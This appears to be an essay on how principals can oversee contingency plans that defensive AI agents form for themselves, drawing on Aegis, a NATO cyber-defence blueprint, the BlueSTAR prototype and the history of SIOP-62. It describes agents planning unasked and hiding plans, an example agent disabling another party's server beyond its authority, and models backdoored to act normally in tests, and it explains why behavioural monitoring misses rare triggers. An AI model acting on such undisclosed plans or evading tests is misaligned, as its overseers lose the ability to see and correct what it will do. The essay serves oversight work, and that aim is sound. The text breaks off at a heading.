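# Overseeing the contingency plans that defensive AI systems prepare for themselves

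## What a standing contingency plan is and how a defensive AI comes to hold one

A contingency plan is a course of action that someone decides on before it is needed. Hospitals keep such plans for power cuts, and navies keep them for missile attacks. A standing contingency plan stays in force until its triggering condition occurs or someone withdraws it, and many are never carried out.

AI systems can hold standing plans too. A protective system is an AI system whose task is to defend something, such as a computer network, a ship or a territory, and it may need a response ready before an attack comes. People often write that response, but a system that can plan can also work one out for itself, without being asked and without telling anyone. Its principal, the person or body that it acts for and that answers for what it does, is then responsible for a plan the principal has never seen.

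An agent has a standing plan if, before an attack, it is already set to respond in a particular way under particular conditions, even if the plan never existed as text. An agent that was always going to shut down a server under those conditions had a standing plan to do so, while one that decided to only after meeting the attack and weighing its options did not. Because a standing plan exists before the attack, the principal has time to find it and change it.

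### The parts of a plan

In a hypothetical case, a group of hospitals runs one network across its sites, and its managers have put an AI agent in charge of defending it. The agent has already decided what to do if it sees signs of spreading ransomware, which is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The agent will cut sites off from the network, revoke staff logins and disable an outside server that seems to be directing the attack. Nobody asked for this plan, and the agent has not reported it.

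Five parts make up the plan:

- The trigger is the condition that sets the plan in motion. "Signs of spreading ransomware" is a loose one. A few locked files at two sites might be enough, or the agent might wait for fifty machines.
- The action is what the system does. The hospital agent has three actions ready, and they could run together or one after another.
- The target is whatever the action falls on. The sites and the logins belong to the hospital group. The outside server belongs to someone else, possibly a business that the attackers broke into first.
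- The authority is the permission under which the system acts. If the principal gives permission beforehand, so that the system needs no fresh order, the system has advance authority. The hospital managers gave a general instruction to defend the network and never mentioned servers elsewhere.
- The stopping condition is what ends the plan and lets normal work resume.

Stopping conditions are hard to settle. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype agent that defends company networks, tested against seven kinds of attack on two live test networks. The agent can isolate a machine or block logins over the network, and someone must lift those measures later. Other responses, such as revoking a credential or deleting an account, are permanent. Lifting a restriction too early lets an attacker with a stolen credential back in, but the disruption to the organisation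 grows for as long as the restriction stays. The stolen credential still works after every visible trace of the theft is gone, so the defender cannot tell from its sensors when the danger has passed. For the hospital group, this could leave sites cut off from shared records with no clear point at which to reconnect them.

### Plans that a ship's crew writes

Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, is the clearest example of a fielded weapon with a standing plan. The Navy began designing it in the late 1960s. Its radar can follow more than 100 objects at once, and the system can detect a threat and choose a weapon without human help. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, explains how crews prepare the system.

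Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats in the region. Operators then write if-then rules, known as doctrine statements, and load them at a console. The rules sort objects on the radar by position, course, speed, identity, whether they are approaching the ship, and how they answer an electronic friend-or-foe signal. For example, under one statement the system might treat an airborne object as hostile and prepare to fire if the object is approaching above a set speed, is inside a set range and gives no friendly reply. Crews should update the statements when the ship moves to another region, where the threats differ.

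People also authorize these plans. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) described a doctrine review board of officers and senior enlisted crew on each ship. The board reviews the coming mission and prepares "packages" of behaviour that the captain can activate. According to Montgomery, the Navy also requires a human decision before the system fires. Crews write a pause for that decision into the doctrine statements, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers.

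Operators can have the text of a plan and still not understand it. Aegis operators told Montgomery that they did not trust the system to run with less human involvement, partly because the radar can miss real objects and report false ones, and partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interact inside the machine. Montgomery relied on interviews and did not test anyone's understanding, but people often understand each rule in a large set without understanding the rules' combined effect.

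### An agent that plans for itself

A NATO research group went further and designed an agent that would write its own plans. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) sets out a general blueprint for software that defends the computers aboard a military vehicle, ship or drone. The group expected enemy malware to get in and enemy jamming to cut the platform off from headquarters. They also doubted that the people aboard would have the skill or time to fight the malware, so the agent would have to do it alone.

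In their terms, a plan is a sequence or branching graph of actions that the agent generates to bring about a state it prefers. The plan can be conditional, with choices that depend on what the agent perceives. To produce it, a planner works out what the agent could do and an action selector decides what it must do.

The planner relies on two functions. The first, *f*<sub>a</sub>, takes the current situation and returns the actions possible in it. The second, *f*<sub>w</sub>, takes a situation and an action and returns the situations that might follow, perhaps with a probability for each. Suppose a vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed unexpectedly and the agent detects an unfamiliar radio transmission. Then *f*<sub>a</sub> might return three options: do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the whole computer system. For each option, *f*<sub>w</sub> returns the situations that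 might follow, *f*<sub>a</sub> returns the actions possible in each, and the process repeats. The result is a tree of possible futures in which every path is a candidate plan. The selector compares the candidates with the agent's goals and picks one. In an emergency, it picks one of the first plans the planner produces.

Kott and colleagues gave humans a fragile role in this process. In one of their examples, the agent finds an application behaving suspiciously and asks headquarters whether to delete it. If headquarters answers, the agent carries out the order or explains why it cannot. If no answer comes, the agent decides locally, so it has authority in advance to act when headquarters is silent. The blueprint allows the agent to take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides, and only within its rules of engagement. The hospital agent's plan to disable somebody else's server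 would break that limit.

A later overview, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), keeps the planner and the selector and also allows the agent to adjust a plan while carrying it out. The agent could therefore carry out a different plan from the one its principal approved.

### Written and tacit plans

A doctrine statement is a plan written where people can read it, such as in a rule set, a file or an agent's saved notes. A tacit plan is an unwritten, settled tendency to act in a certain way under a certain condition. It is stored in a model's learned parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

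Kott and colleagues sketched three ways for their agent to learn, two of which show the difference well. In one, the agent keeps a collection of past episodes, each a list of actions with a score for its outcome. Suppose it has just taken actions 13 and 76, and its goal is a score of at least 0.75. It searches the collection and finds an episode that ran 13, 76, 6, 52 and scored 0.83, so it proceeds to actions 6 and 52. Anyone who can open the collection can find the episode and predict this choice.

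In the other sketch, a neural network takes in the agent's recent actions and observations and returns a value for each possible next action. In an example with three actions, the values are 0.07, 0.023 and 0.79, and the agent takes the third. An engineer can log those values, but there is no entry to look up for a situation that has not yet occurred, so the engineer would have to present the network with that situation and see what it returns. Kott and colleagues noted that a practical version could have thousands of possible actions and observations, far too many to try in every combination.

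ARI, an American policy group that wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, made a similar distinction in April 2026. Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile system run on fixed if-then code, and engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output. Machine-learning systems learn their decision rules in training, and their behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict. This technical difference holds whether or not one agrees with ARI about regulation.

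Many current systems combine the two. *COHORT* (2026) sorts cyber-defence agents into four types. Scripted agents follow fixed sequences, and planning-based agents build sequences from a model of the network. Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error, and people find the resulting policies opaque. Language-model agents can explain their actions in words. A language-model agent may keep a plan in its notes and also have tendencies that do not appear there.

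The BlueSTAR prototype combines fixed rules with a language model. The rules deal with threats in a set order, starting with harm to physical equipment and then attackers who are moving between machines. The language model works from a rolling memory that lists open threats, past actions and the reason for each. An overseer can read that memory to learn what the agent did and why, but it is mostly a history and doesn't show what the agent would do in an attack unlike any so far.

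One of the BlueSTAR experiments suggests what a tacit tendency might look like. Boboila and colleagues fed raw security logs to a language model during a live attack, but carried out none of its orders. The model issued 469 orders, 313 of which would have isolated the defender's own machine. A more capable model, tested on 20 samples of the logs, ordered a machine to be isolated every time and never chose a correct action. When the first model was given condensed reports instead of raw logs, it issued four orders, all correct.

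Nobody had written a rule to isolate machines when the evidence is confusing. Boboila and colleagues attribute the failure to noisy input, which is probably correct, and a model that misreads its surroundings does not necessarily hold a plan. But the practical problem for a principal is much the same, because the model reliably does a certain thing under a certain condition and no file records this behavior.

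### Why a system plans unasked

Speed is the most obvious reason. The military news site Task & Purpose reported that the crew of the destroyer USS Carney had only seconds to respond to ballistic missiles fired from Yemen. Attacks on networks leave more time, but often not enough for people to meet and agree on a response. Boboila and colleagues cite an average of 29 minutes between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine, and the fastest case on record took 27 seconds. If a hospital group needs a manager's approval to respond at three in the morning, ransomware may reach every site before the approval arrives.

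A defender that will have no time to think during an attack has to do its thinking beforehand. Feldman and colleagues compared combat between intelligent machines to unarmed fighting, in which fighters study each other first and then strike by trained reflex, because anyone who stops to reflect during an exchange is exposed. The analogy explains why designers would want systems to prepare such reflexes, but it offers little evidence of how often real systems do.

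Another reason is that principals cannot list every attack in advance, so they tend to name a goal and leave the means open. Kott and colleagues asked for an agent that keeps all of a vehicle's relevant computer functions available and intact. They also required its plans to be nontrivial and not obvious to an adversary. An agent that meets this requirement will sometimes make plans that its principal would not have guessed either.

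Planning is also part of being good at defence. A capable defender anticipates what the attacker might do next and what its own response would break. Kott and colleagues considered letting their agent practise while a vehicle is parked and no attack is under way. It might, for instance, close and reopen a communication port and observe the effect on the rest of the vehicle. They thought this unsuitable for most military situations, but the idea shows how preparation follows from the task of defence. An agent that has learned what each action does is better placed when an attack comes, and it has also built up much of the material for a standing plan.

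An agent can leave a plan unreported without intending to deceive, simply because nobody told it to report the plan. The problem is worse for a military agent, which needs to hide from malware, so the NATO blueprint calls for stealth and as little communication as possible. The blueprint also requires the agent to supply, on request, data from which a controller can judge its trustworthiness, but the controller has to know what to ask for.

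None of these works reports a fielded protective system that held an undisclosed plan of its own. Montgomery described a fielded system, but its crew writes the plans. The BlueSTAR prototype ran on test networks, and Kott and colleagues knew of no existing agent with the capabilities they proposed. The case for looking for undisclosed plans rests on how protective systems work and what their designers ask of them.

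### Why ordinary monitoring misses such plans

Organisations usually supervise software by watching what it does. That works for frequent behaviour, but a contingency plan does nothing visible until its trigger occurs.

A short calculation shows how little a quiet period proves. Let *q* be the probability that the trigger occurs on any one day, and suppose that one day's events do not affect the next. The probability that it fails to occur on a given day is 1 − *q*, and the probability that it fails to occur on *n* days running is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of seeing the plan run at least once in *n* days is therefore

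1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *q*, the chance that the trigger occurs on a given day, is 1 in 10,000, a principal who watches for a year has about a 3.6% chance of seeing the plan at least once. The chance is about 31% over ten years and reaches 50% after about 19 years. If *q* were 1 in 100, the chance over a single year would be about 97%.

The same arithmetic shows that when a plan's trigger is rare, a principal can learn almost nothing about whether the plan exists from a year in which nothing happens. Suppose the hospital managers think it as likely as not that their agent has a plan with a 1-in-10,000 trigger. After an uneventful year, they should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 49%.

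A constant *q* is a simplification, because real attacks come in waves and an attacker who guesses the trigger can set it off on purpose. Watching many copies of the same agent at once would help, if someone collects the results. A hundred copies, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance a day, would give about a 97% chance of at least one sighting in a year.

Even then, the managers would not learn that their agent revokes staff logins until doctors could no longer log in. To learn of the plan earlier, someone has to read the agent's records or test the agent with staged attacks.

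### The nuclear planning chain

Governments have faced a version of this problem with plans that people wrote. From 1960 until 2003, the United States had a single plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff in Omaha (the "target staff") wrote it until the end of the Cold War. *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a report by congressional auditors at GAO, describes how instructions reached the target staff in four steps.

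| Who | Document | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| President | A directive, generally quite broad | National objectives, the need for a range of attack options, broad categories of target |
| Secretary of Defense | Policy guidance of fewer than 20 pages | Planning assumptions, targeting objectives, constraints such as limits on unintended damage |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A nuclear annex of about 250 pages to the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP) | The number of attack options, the purpose of each and the circumstances for its use, the damage required |
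| Target staff | The SIOP | The installations to attack and the weapon for each |

Each step added detail. A president could ask for a range of options and name broad categories of target, but the target staff decided which installations to put on the list. A new plan took about 18 months to prepare, and one came into effect every October. The hospital managers are in roughly the president's position, except that their agent has no Secretary or Joint Chiefs above it to turn "defend the network" into something more exact. The agent also planned without being ordered to, unlike the target staff.

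GAO could not see the policy documents or the details of the plans, and it acknowledged that this limited how well it could verify that the process worked as officials described. The process is a useful precedent because leaders gave broad instructions for an event that never happened, specialists turned those instructions into detailed plans, and for decades the leaders saw little of them.

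## What civilian leaders could see of the first nuclear war plans

Between 1959 and 1962, American civilians tried several times to find out what their country's nuclear war plan would do. A consultant wrote questions about a document that he believed his superiors had never heard of. Scientists went to inspect the planners' work. The White House asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how many people would die. Each attempt revealed facts that the others had not.

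Until 1960, the main military commands each planned their own nuclear strikes. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that ran the long-range bombers and missiles, expected to hit about half of the scheduled targets. Commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific expected to hit the rest, and the commands were often interested in the same places. In August 1960 the Chiefs told General Thomas Power, the commander of SAC, to set up the target staff in Omaha and write a single plan. His staff finished SIOP-62, named after the fiscal year 1962, in a few months, and it took effect on 15 April 1961. These dates come from a briefing that the Chiefs prepared for President Kennedy, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961).

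### A document the secretaries had not heard of

Daniel Ellsberg later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. In 1959 he was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded mainly by the Air Force. That year he joined a study of how the Pacific command controlled its nuclear weapons, and the admiral in charge let the group talk to anyone and see anything. Ellsberg's resulting knowledge of the war plans was "almost unique for a civilian", according to *Nuclear War Planning & Study of Crises*, a page on his website.

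In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg wrote that the Chiefs kept the JSCP, their instructions to the war planners, from the civilian secretaries of defense. The secretaries did not know the document's title, so they could not ask to read it. A civilian who asked in general terms about war plans could get a truthful answer that never mentioned the JSCP.

The University of Massachusetts holds a list that Ellsberg wrote, *Questions on the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP), 1960*. The list is good evidence that he knew of the JSCP in 1960 and wanted someone to explain it, but it does not establish what the secretaries knew. The main source for that is Ellsberg himself. The plan's existence was no longer secret from the president by September 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff named the JSCP near the start of their briefing to Kennedy.

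The contents stayed secret for much longer. Nukestrat's *Nuclear Brief* (2005) reported that when the Pentagon released the JSCP's 1996 nuclear supplement, it deleted almost everything except the outline.

### The inspection in Omaha

The first outside inspection of the SIOP came about because the Navy suspected that the Air Force would use the new plan to claim a larger share of the country's weapons. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who led the Navy, pressed for someone to look into it. George Rathjens, a scientist on the White House staff, told the story in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986*. President Eisenhower instructed his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, in writing to examine the plan. Rathjens first went to Omaha to look around, then returned with Kistiakowsky and Herbert Scoville of the CIA. The target staff briefed them from 3 to 5 November 1960.

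Kistiakowsky's report to the president, *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, was fairly mild. He found that the staff was following its directives, which rested on a policy Eisenhower had approved. He thought the plan was the best anyone could expect in the circumstances and should take effect. He also wanted a review of the directives and methods before the staff wrote the next plan.

His group did find that the planners' description of their method was misleading. The briefers had stressed the objectivity of the process, in which a points system scored each target's military worth and computers worked from the scores. When the group followed the procedure step by step, they found so much human judgment that the points and the computing seemed to matter very little. The staff had calculated two very important parts of the plan by computer, but then redid them by judgment and didn't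 use the computer results.

Burke took a similar view of the points. The planners had one scale for military targets and another for cities and industry. The two were mathematically incompatible, so the planners made up a third, which Burke called an arbitrary judgment with "no real mathematical validity" in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*.

Rathjens also tried a test of his own. At the end of a visit, he asked for an atlas, picked the Soviet city that seemed most like Hiroshima and looked up what the plan would do to it. He remembered finding one weapon of at least four megatons, about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, with three more of over a megaton each as backup. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (2004) gives a smaller example from the declassified papers. The plan's damage criteria called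 for three 80-kiloton weapons against a city like Nagasaki, which a single bomb of about 20 kilotons devastated in 1945. Rathjens may have misremembered the sizes, or his city may have had military sites nearby. His test was still clever, because it required no knowledge of the points system and turned an abstract damage requirement into something an outsider could judge.

Rathjens remembered Eisenhower as visibly upset by the report and doubtful about Power. Rathjens expected SAC to have a new commander within a week, but Eisenhower took no action. The memorandum is much calmer than Rathjens's recollection, though the two may differ less than they appear to, because the government still withholds three of Kistiakowsky's four reasons for wanting a review. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, found from the target staff's declassified histories that Power was unmoved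 by criticism from Kistiakowsky, the Army and the Navy, and resolved to carry on under the existing guidance.

### Approval without the plan

Less than a month after the inspection, Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's secretary of defense, met the Chiefs and the senior commanders in Omaha to decide whether to adopt the plan. Power and his staff gave what Burke called "a very comprehensive and very smooth presentation". The pressure to approve it was great. The briefings were long and complex, and Gates and the naval officers asked nearly all the questions.

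The meeting approved SIOP-62 based on Power's presentation. Nobody there had studied the plan, and the list of targets would not be available for several more days. Burke still thought the decision justified, because Navy officers had worked on the plan in Omaha and everyone agreed that it was better than the old ones. But even insiders had little information. *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP* (1960), a Navy staff paper from a month earlier, includes an apology for relying on incomplete documents and "fragmentary" information.

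Burke wanted a group in Washington, under the Chiefs, to test the plan in a war game. The target staff might run a game too, but he thought this smacked of the staff inspecting itself.

### What SIOP-62 contained

The government has never declassified a SIOP. Most of what outsiders know about the first one comes from a secret history by SAC's historians, which the Pentagon and a federal appeals panel released in stages. Burr drew the main figures from it.

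The plan had 1,043 aim points, with 706 in the Soviet Union and 337 in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. An aim point, or "desired ground zero", is the spot where planners want a weapon to explode. One aim point could cover several installations close together, such as an airfield, a headquarters and a factory. The planners had narrowed more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations.

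Policy required a delivery assurance of at least 75%, meaning at least a 75% chance that a weapon would reach the point of release over the target. The plan averaged 85%. That may look like a small excess, but assurance becomes expensive as it rises. If each weapon has a 60% chance of getting through, and the weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* weapons arrives is

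1 − 0.4<sup>*n*</sup>

Two weapons give an 84% chance that at least one arrives, three give about 94% and four give about 97%. A planner who wants 97% needs twice as many weapons as one who accepts 75%. All the weapons that arrive explode, so assigning four instead of two raises the average number of explosions from 1.2 to 2.4.

Rathjens put the chance of a weapon getting through at 50% to 70%. He recalled that the Pentagon had asked for destruction levels of around 90%, though he was unsure of that number. He was describing damage expectancy, the estimated probability that an attack damages a target to the required level. Nobody had set a maximum, and he recalled that Omaha treated the Pentagon's figure as a minimum and aimed for 97%. Documents support the general picture. According to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, the plan set a 95% assurance of destroying targets that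 directly threatened the United States.

The plan offered 16 options, which differed by warning time. Option 1 launched the forces on alert at once, and option 16 assumed 28 hours to get everything ready. A president could choose how much force to send, but not a different kind of war. The Marine Corps commandant complained that the plan had a single target list and did not distinguish between communist countries that were fighting the United States and those that were not.

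Fallout from the strikes would have exceeded the Chiefs' own limits on radiation doses. Burke had told his officers that the planners adjusted the weapons several times to bring fallout within the limits at selected check points. Both statements could be true if the places with the most fallout had no check points, but the released text is not enough to tell.

The Chiefs gave Kennedy slightly different totals nine months after the plan's approval:

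| | Target staff's history | Briefing to Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Aim points | 1,043 | 1,060 |
| Options | 16 | 14 |
| Preparation time for the largest attack | 28 hours | 14 hours or more |

The plan may have changed in the meantime, or the two texts may use different counting methods. The differences are too small to affect the argument here.

### The briefing to Kennedy

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed Kennedy on the plan on 13 September 1961, when it had been in force for five months. In *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine*, a thesis for the Air Force's Air University, Wyrick (2016) described the briefing as the first time Kennedy was officially told of the plan, although his staff had been asking about it since the spring.

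The briefing gave Kennedy plain figures for the size of the attack. With almost no warning, the United States could launch 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. With full preparation, it could launch 2,244 carrying 3,267 weapons. Kennedy also learned that he could order the plan as retaliation or as a pre-emptive strike, and that it had a few "withholds", parts that he could hold back. He could spare the Soviet Union's satellite countries, except for their air defences, and in principle he could rule out direct attacks on cities.

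The Chiefs advised Kennedy against using that freedom. The planners had designed the SIOP "for execution as a whole", with later waves of bombers relying on the damage done by earlier ones. If he held part of the force back, the enemy might destroy it on the ground. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, many close to cities, so the Chiefs doubted that Soviet leaders could tell a limited attack from a total one. Once Kennedy gave the order, there was no effective way to rework the plan quickly for different circumstances.

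Kennedy learned that the plan was rigid, which was probably the most important thing to know about it. But the briefing was vague on several points where the military already had better information. In June, the Chiefs had estimated deaths in the Soviet Union and China at over 200 million. In September, they told Kennedy only that casualties would be "many millions" even if he spared the cities. They had also estimated in June that a pre-emptive attack would severely damage just 42% of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces, according to Unredacted. In September, they said only that they expected "some portion" of the Soviet long-range force to strike the United States. They also mentioned rules to protect allies from the effects of the attack, but did not say that the plan's fallout exceeded the limits. The released text lacks the slides, one of which may have included a number.

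Kennedy's staff also analyzed the plan themselves. A week earlier, the White House aide Carl Kaysen had written a critique of SIOP-62 that proposed an alternative, a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's intercontinental forces. A summary survives as *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961), which an officer on the Chiefs' staff circulated the day after Kaysen wrote his critique, describes him as a Harvard economist who had been at the White House for about a month and was said to have "considerable status and influence". So an outsider was able to produce a serious alternative to the plan after a few weeks' access.

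According to Wyrick, Kennedy rejected the plan as too inflexible to use. But it remained the country's war plan until 1 August 1962, when a plan based on revised guidance from his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, replaced it.

### How many will die?

In the spring of 1961 Ellsberg, by then a consultant to the secretary of defense, drafted a question asking the Joint Chiefs how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if they carried out their plans for general war. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) explained that he did not expect them to have an answer, because Air Force planners he knew were convinced that nobody had ever worked it out. He left other countries out of the question so that the Chiefs could not ask for extra time to count the dead in places such as Albania. He hoped that an embarrassed silence would help the secretary get the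 plans changed.

Robert Komer, a White House aide, sent the question in Kennedy's name, and the Chiefs answered within about a week. Ellsberg remembered the answer as a graph on a single sheet, starting at 275 million deaths in the first hours and rising in a straight line to 325 million after six months, as people died of injuries and fallout. He then drafted a second question about the rest of the world. The reply added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps another 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries nearby, such as Finland, Austria and India. Ellsberg rounded the total to 600 million, which did not include deaths from a Soviet counterattack.

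A declassified report from June 1961 allows a comparison. The Chiefs wrote it during the Berlin crisis to help the White House answer questions from former secretary of state Dean Acheson. Unredacted published the report's figures for an attack by the full force.

| | Ellsberg's recollection | Chiefs' report, June 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | No separate figure | About 108 million deaths |
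| China | No separate figure | About 104 million deaths |
| Both together | 275 million, rising to 325 million | About 212 million deaths |
| Eastern Europe | About 100 million | 2.6 million casualties in Poland |
| Worldwide | About 600 million | No comparable figure |

The June figures are also flawed. The report put Soviet deaths at 108 million, or 54% of the population, but 108 million is only about 50% of the 217 million people it assumed.

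Ellsberg's numbers are much higher than those in the June report. His graph counted deaths over six months, which might explain some of the gap, but even his figure for the first hours is 63 million higher than the June total. The figures for Eastern Europe are even harder to reconcile. The Soviet Union's European satellites had about 100 million people, so Ellsberg's figure implies that nearly all of them would die, while the June report gives 2.6 million expected casualties in Poland, a country of about 30 million. The Chiefs may have used different assumptions in each reply, or Ellsberg may have remembered some figures wrongly.

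Ellsberg's nuclear documents are lost, so they cannot be used to check his figure of 600 million. Before the Pentagon Papers came out, he gave the documents to his brother Harry, who buried them in a local dump. A tropical storm then washed out the site, and nearly a year of searching failed to find them, according to the documentary *An Ordinary Insanity* (2026). Ellsberg repeated the figure in that film, recorded about a year before he died. His consistency is to his credit, but it is not independent confirmation. The University of Massachusetts does have his handwritten notes on SIOP-62 from about 1964, which a historian could check for casualty figures.

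The documents show that the Chiefs expected their plan to kill more than 200 million people in two countries, and that they could say so when asked. That number was probably too low. Ellsberg cited research by Lynn Eden of Stanford University, who found that the planners left fire out of their estimates because they thought it harder to predict than blast or fallout. The estimate came from a model built for planning attacks, and a president reading the total would not have known that it left out fire.

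### Why the plan was so hard to see

Several obstacles had little to do with deliberate concealment, including the form of the plan. Burr concluded that the SIOP was essentially a stack of strike timing sheets, each of which set out how and when one bomber or missile would reach its target without another American weapon destroying it on the way. The full force had more than 2,000 bombers and missiles, so the stack ran to thousands of sheets.

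A secretary of defense could have read every sheet and still not known how many people would die, because no sheet contained that number and someone had to calculate it from all of them. The Aegis crews had the same problem on a smaller scale with their doctrine statements. So access to a plan isn't enough, and a principal also has to ask someone to work out the plan's combined effects.

Busy leaders relied on briefings, which are a sensible way to explain thousands of pages. But the briefer chooses what to include, and those at the December meeting had nothing to check the presentation against. Rathjens avoided this problem by using his atlas to choose an example himself.

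The planners' isolation made things worse. They worked in Omaha, about 1,000 miles from Washington, and most had come from one organisation. Air Force officers held every key post on the target staff except deputy director, and almost all of them had a second job at SAC, as Burke complained. Wyrick blamed SIOP-62 on this isolation. In his view, SAC had rewarded loyalty and punished dissent for so long that its planners had lost touch with what political leaders wanted.

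Secrecy rules also limited who could argue. People without a clearance often did not know that the clearance existed, as The New York Review of Books noted in a review of Ellsberg's memoir. Rathjens described a case from another visit to Omaha, when Power wanted to persuade a White House committee that the country needed a new bomber. Only two members had clearance to see satellite photographs, so Power cleared the rest on his own initiative and showed them railway spurs and remote roads that he said would become Soviet missile sites. The committee saw no proof of this in the pictures, but Power, whose budget was at stake, had decided what they could see and when.

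The hospital managers in the earlier example could face all of these obstacles even if the agent meant no harm. They might not know which file to ask for, or they might read the agent's tidy summary instead of its notes. They might also see each planned action without realizing that together the actions would close every emergency department at once.

### How far the precedent carries over

The nuclear record does not show planners defying their leaders. On 12 February 1960, Eisenhower approved the central policy of attacking a mix of military and urban-industrial targets, with at least a 75% chance of delivering a weapon to each. Kistiakowsky found that the staff was carrying out this policy. Rathjens blamed both Omaha and the Pentagon for the scale of the attack, and added that the president or the secretary of defense could have changed it. But the leaders lacked a clear view of what their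 instructions would produce. A principal who finds an alarming plan in an AI system should therefore examine the instructions as well as the system.

Historians also disagree about whether the plan was as foolish as its critics thought. In *To Kill Nations* (2015), Edward Kaplan argues that the Air Force planners had a coherent strategy for winning a nuclear war, formed when the Soviet Union had far fewer ways to strike back. Phil Walton, a retired missile officer, made a narrower case in a comment on Unredacted. He argued that so few of the early bombers and missiles were ready at any moment that planners had to assign several to each important target. The Chiefs also had a reasonable point when they told Kennedy that a response had to be simple to survive the chaos of an attack. The Navy, which supplied much of the criticism, was competing with the Air Force for money.

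These arguments concern whether SIOP-62 was a good plan, but a good plan can be just as hard for its principals to see as a bad one. The arguments do not change what Burke wrote about the December meeting, where senior officials approved the plan without having studied it.

The gaps in the archive are a more serious limit. McNamara went to Omaha in June 1962 for a briefing on the next SIOP, but historians have not found the briefing materials, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In a surviving memorandum from the day before, two of his aides told him that he would not need to disapprove the plan, since the planners had followed the guidance. Kennedy's famous remark to his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race", may have followed a briefing on a different set of war studies, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government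 Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War*. All of this evidence concerns one country over about three years, so it can show how oversight of a plan fails but not how often.

AI systems differ from the target staff in ways that should help a principal oversee them. Nobody could reset General Power's staff to see whether it would produce the same plan again, or stage a convincing nuclear war to see what the forces would do. The managers of a hospital network can copy their agent, watch how the copy responds to a simulated attack, then change one detail and repeat the test. They can also read the agent's saved notes without its permission, and engineers can examine the model's internals, although a tacit plan may be hard to recognise there.

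In other ways, the planners in Omaha were easier to oversee than an AI system. Kistiakowsky understood the mathematics and could question them face to face, so they had to justify their steps to him. Overseers can also question a language model about its plans, but its answers may not match what it would do. Eisenhower could have replaced Power, and a new commander might have brought different habits. If an AI agent is replaced with a fresh copy of the same model, the copy will have the same tacit plans.

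The target staff in Omaha also included Navy officers, who had a reason to complain. They told Burke what worried them, and he helped bring about the inspection. No one from a rival service works alongside the hospital agent, so its managers would have to arrange an independent check themselves, before they had a specific reason to think they needed one.

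## Telling the system what it may plan for

A principal can shape an AI system's plans before finding any of them by writing a planning mandate. This instruction states what the system may plan for, the limits on that planning, and what the system must report. The managers in the hospital example wrote no mandate, but told their agent to defend the network and let it decide everything else.

In the mandate, the managers have to decide what happens to plans that nobody requested. They could ban these plans, allow them if the agent enters each one in a plan register (the managers' list of every plan they know the agent holds), or limit the agent to plans that the managers commission. Each policy reduces readiness somewhat and affects how easily a plan can stay hidden.

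### Banning unrequested plans

Under a ban on advance planning, the agent starts to plan its response only when an attack begins. This would be disastrous for human planners, since even the hurried first SIOP, the US plan for nuclear war, took the target staff in Omaha a few months. A language model can draft a response in seconds, so a ban delays it much less.

The larger loss from a ban on advance planning is scrutiny, because the agent would then plan during an attack, when people are least able to check its work. The managers can show a plan written in advance to doctors, who may notice that it cuts off the blood bank. If the agent writes the same plan at three in the morning while ransomware is spreading, it may act before anyone has read it.

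The scope of the ban is also hard to define. The agent that Kott and colleagues designed defends a vehicle by working through a tree of possible futures, so a ban on all thinking ahead would stop it from doing its job. A narrower ban might cover only saved plans, but an agent can hold the same plan without saving it. The ban would then only have removed the file where someone might have found the plan.

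A ban also discourages honest reports, because an agent that finds an old plan in its notes can't report it without admitting a breach. If engineers penalise the agent in training whenever they see an unrequested plan, they may teach it to stop planning or only to stop writing plans down.

Tacit plans are the hardest to ban, because to obey a ban, the agent would have to know its own tendencies. The language model in the BlueSTAR experiment, which kept ordering machines to be isolated when its logs were confusing, had no plan in its notes that anyone could delete. Engineers can try to train such a tendency away once they know of it, but they cannot easily tell whether they have succeeded. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn about models sabotaged to behave normally in tests and turn against their operators when triggered. Some research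 suggests that this behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests by people trying to provoke it. A tendency that arose by accident may be easier to remove than one a saboteur planted.

The managers can more easily ban an outcome, for instance by requiring that the agent never cut off more than two sites in any simulated attack. They can test that rule, and it applies equally whether the plan is in a file or in the model's parameters.

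### Registering plans or commissioning them

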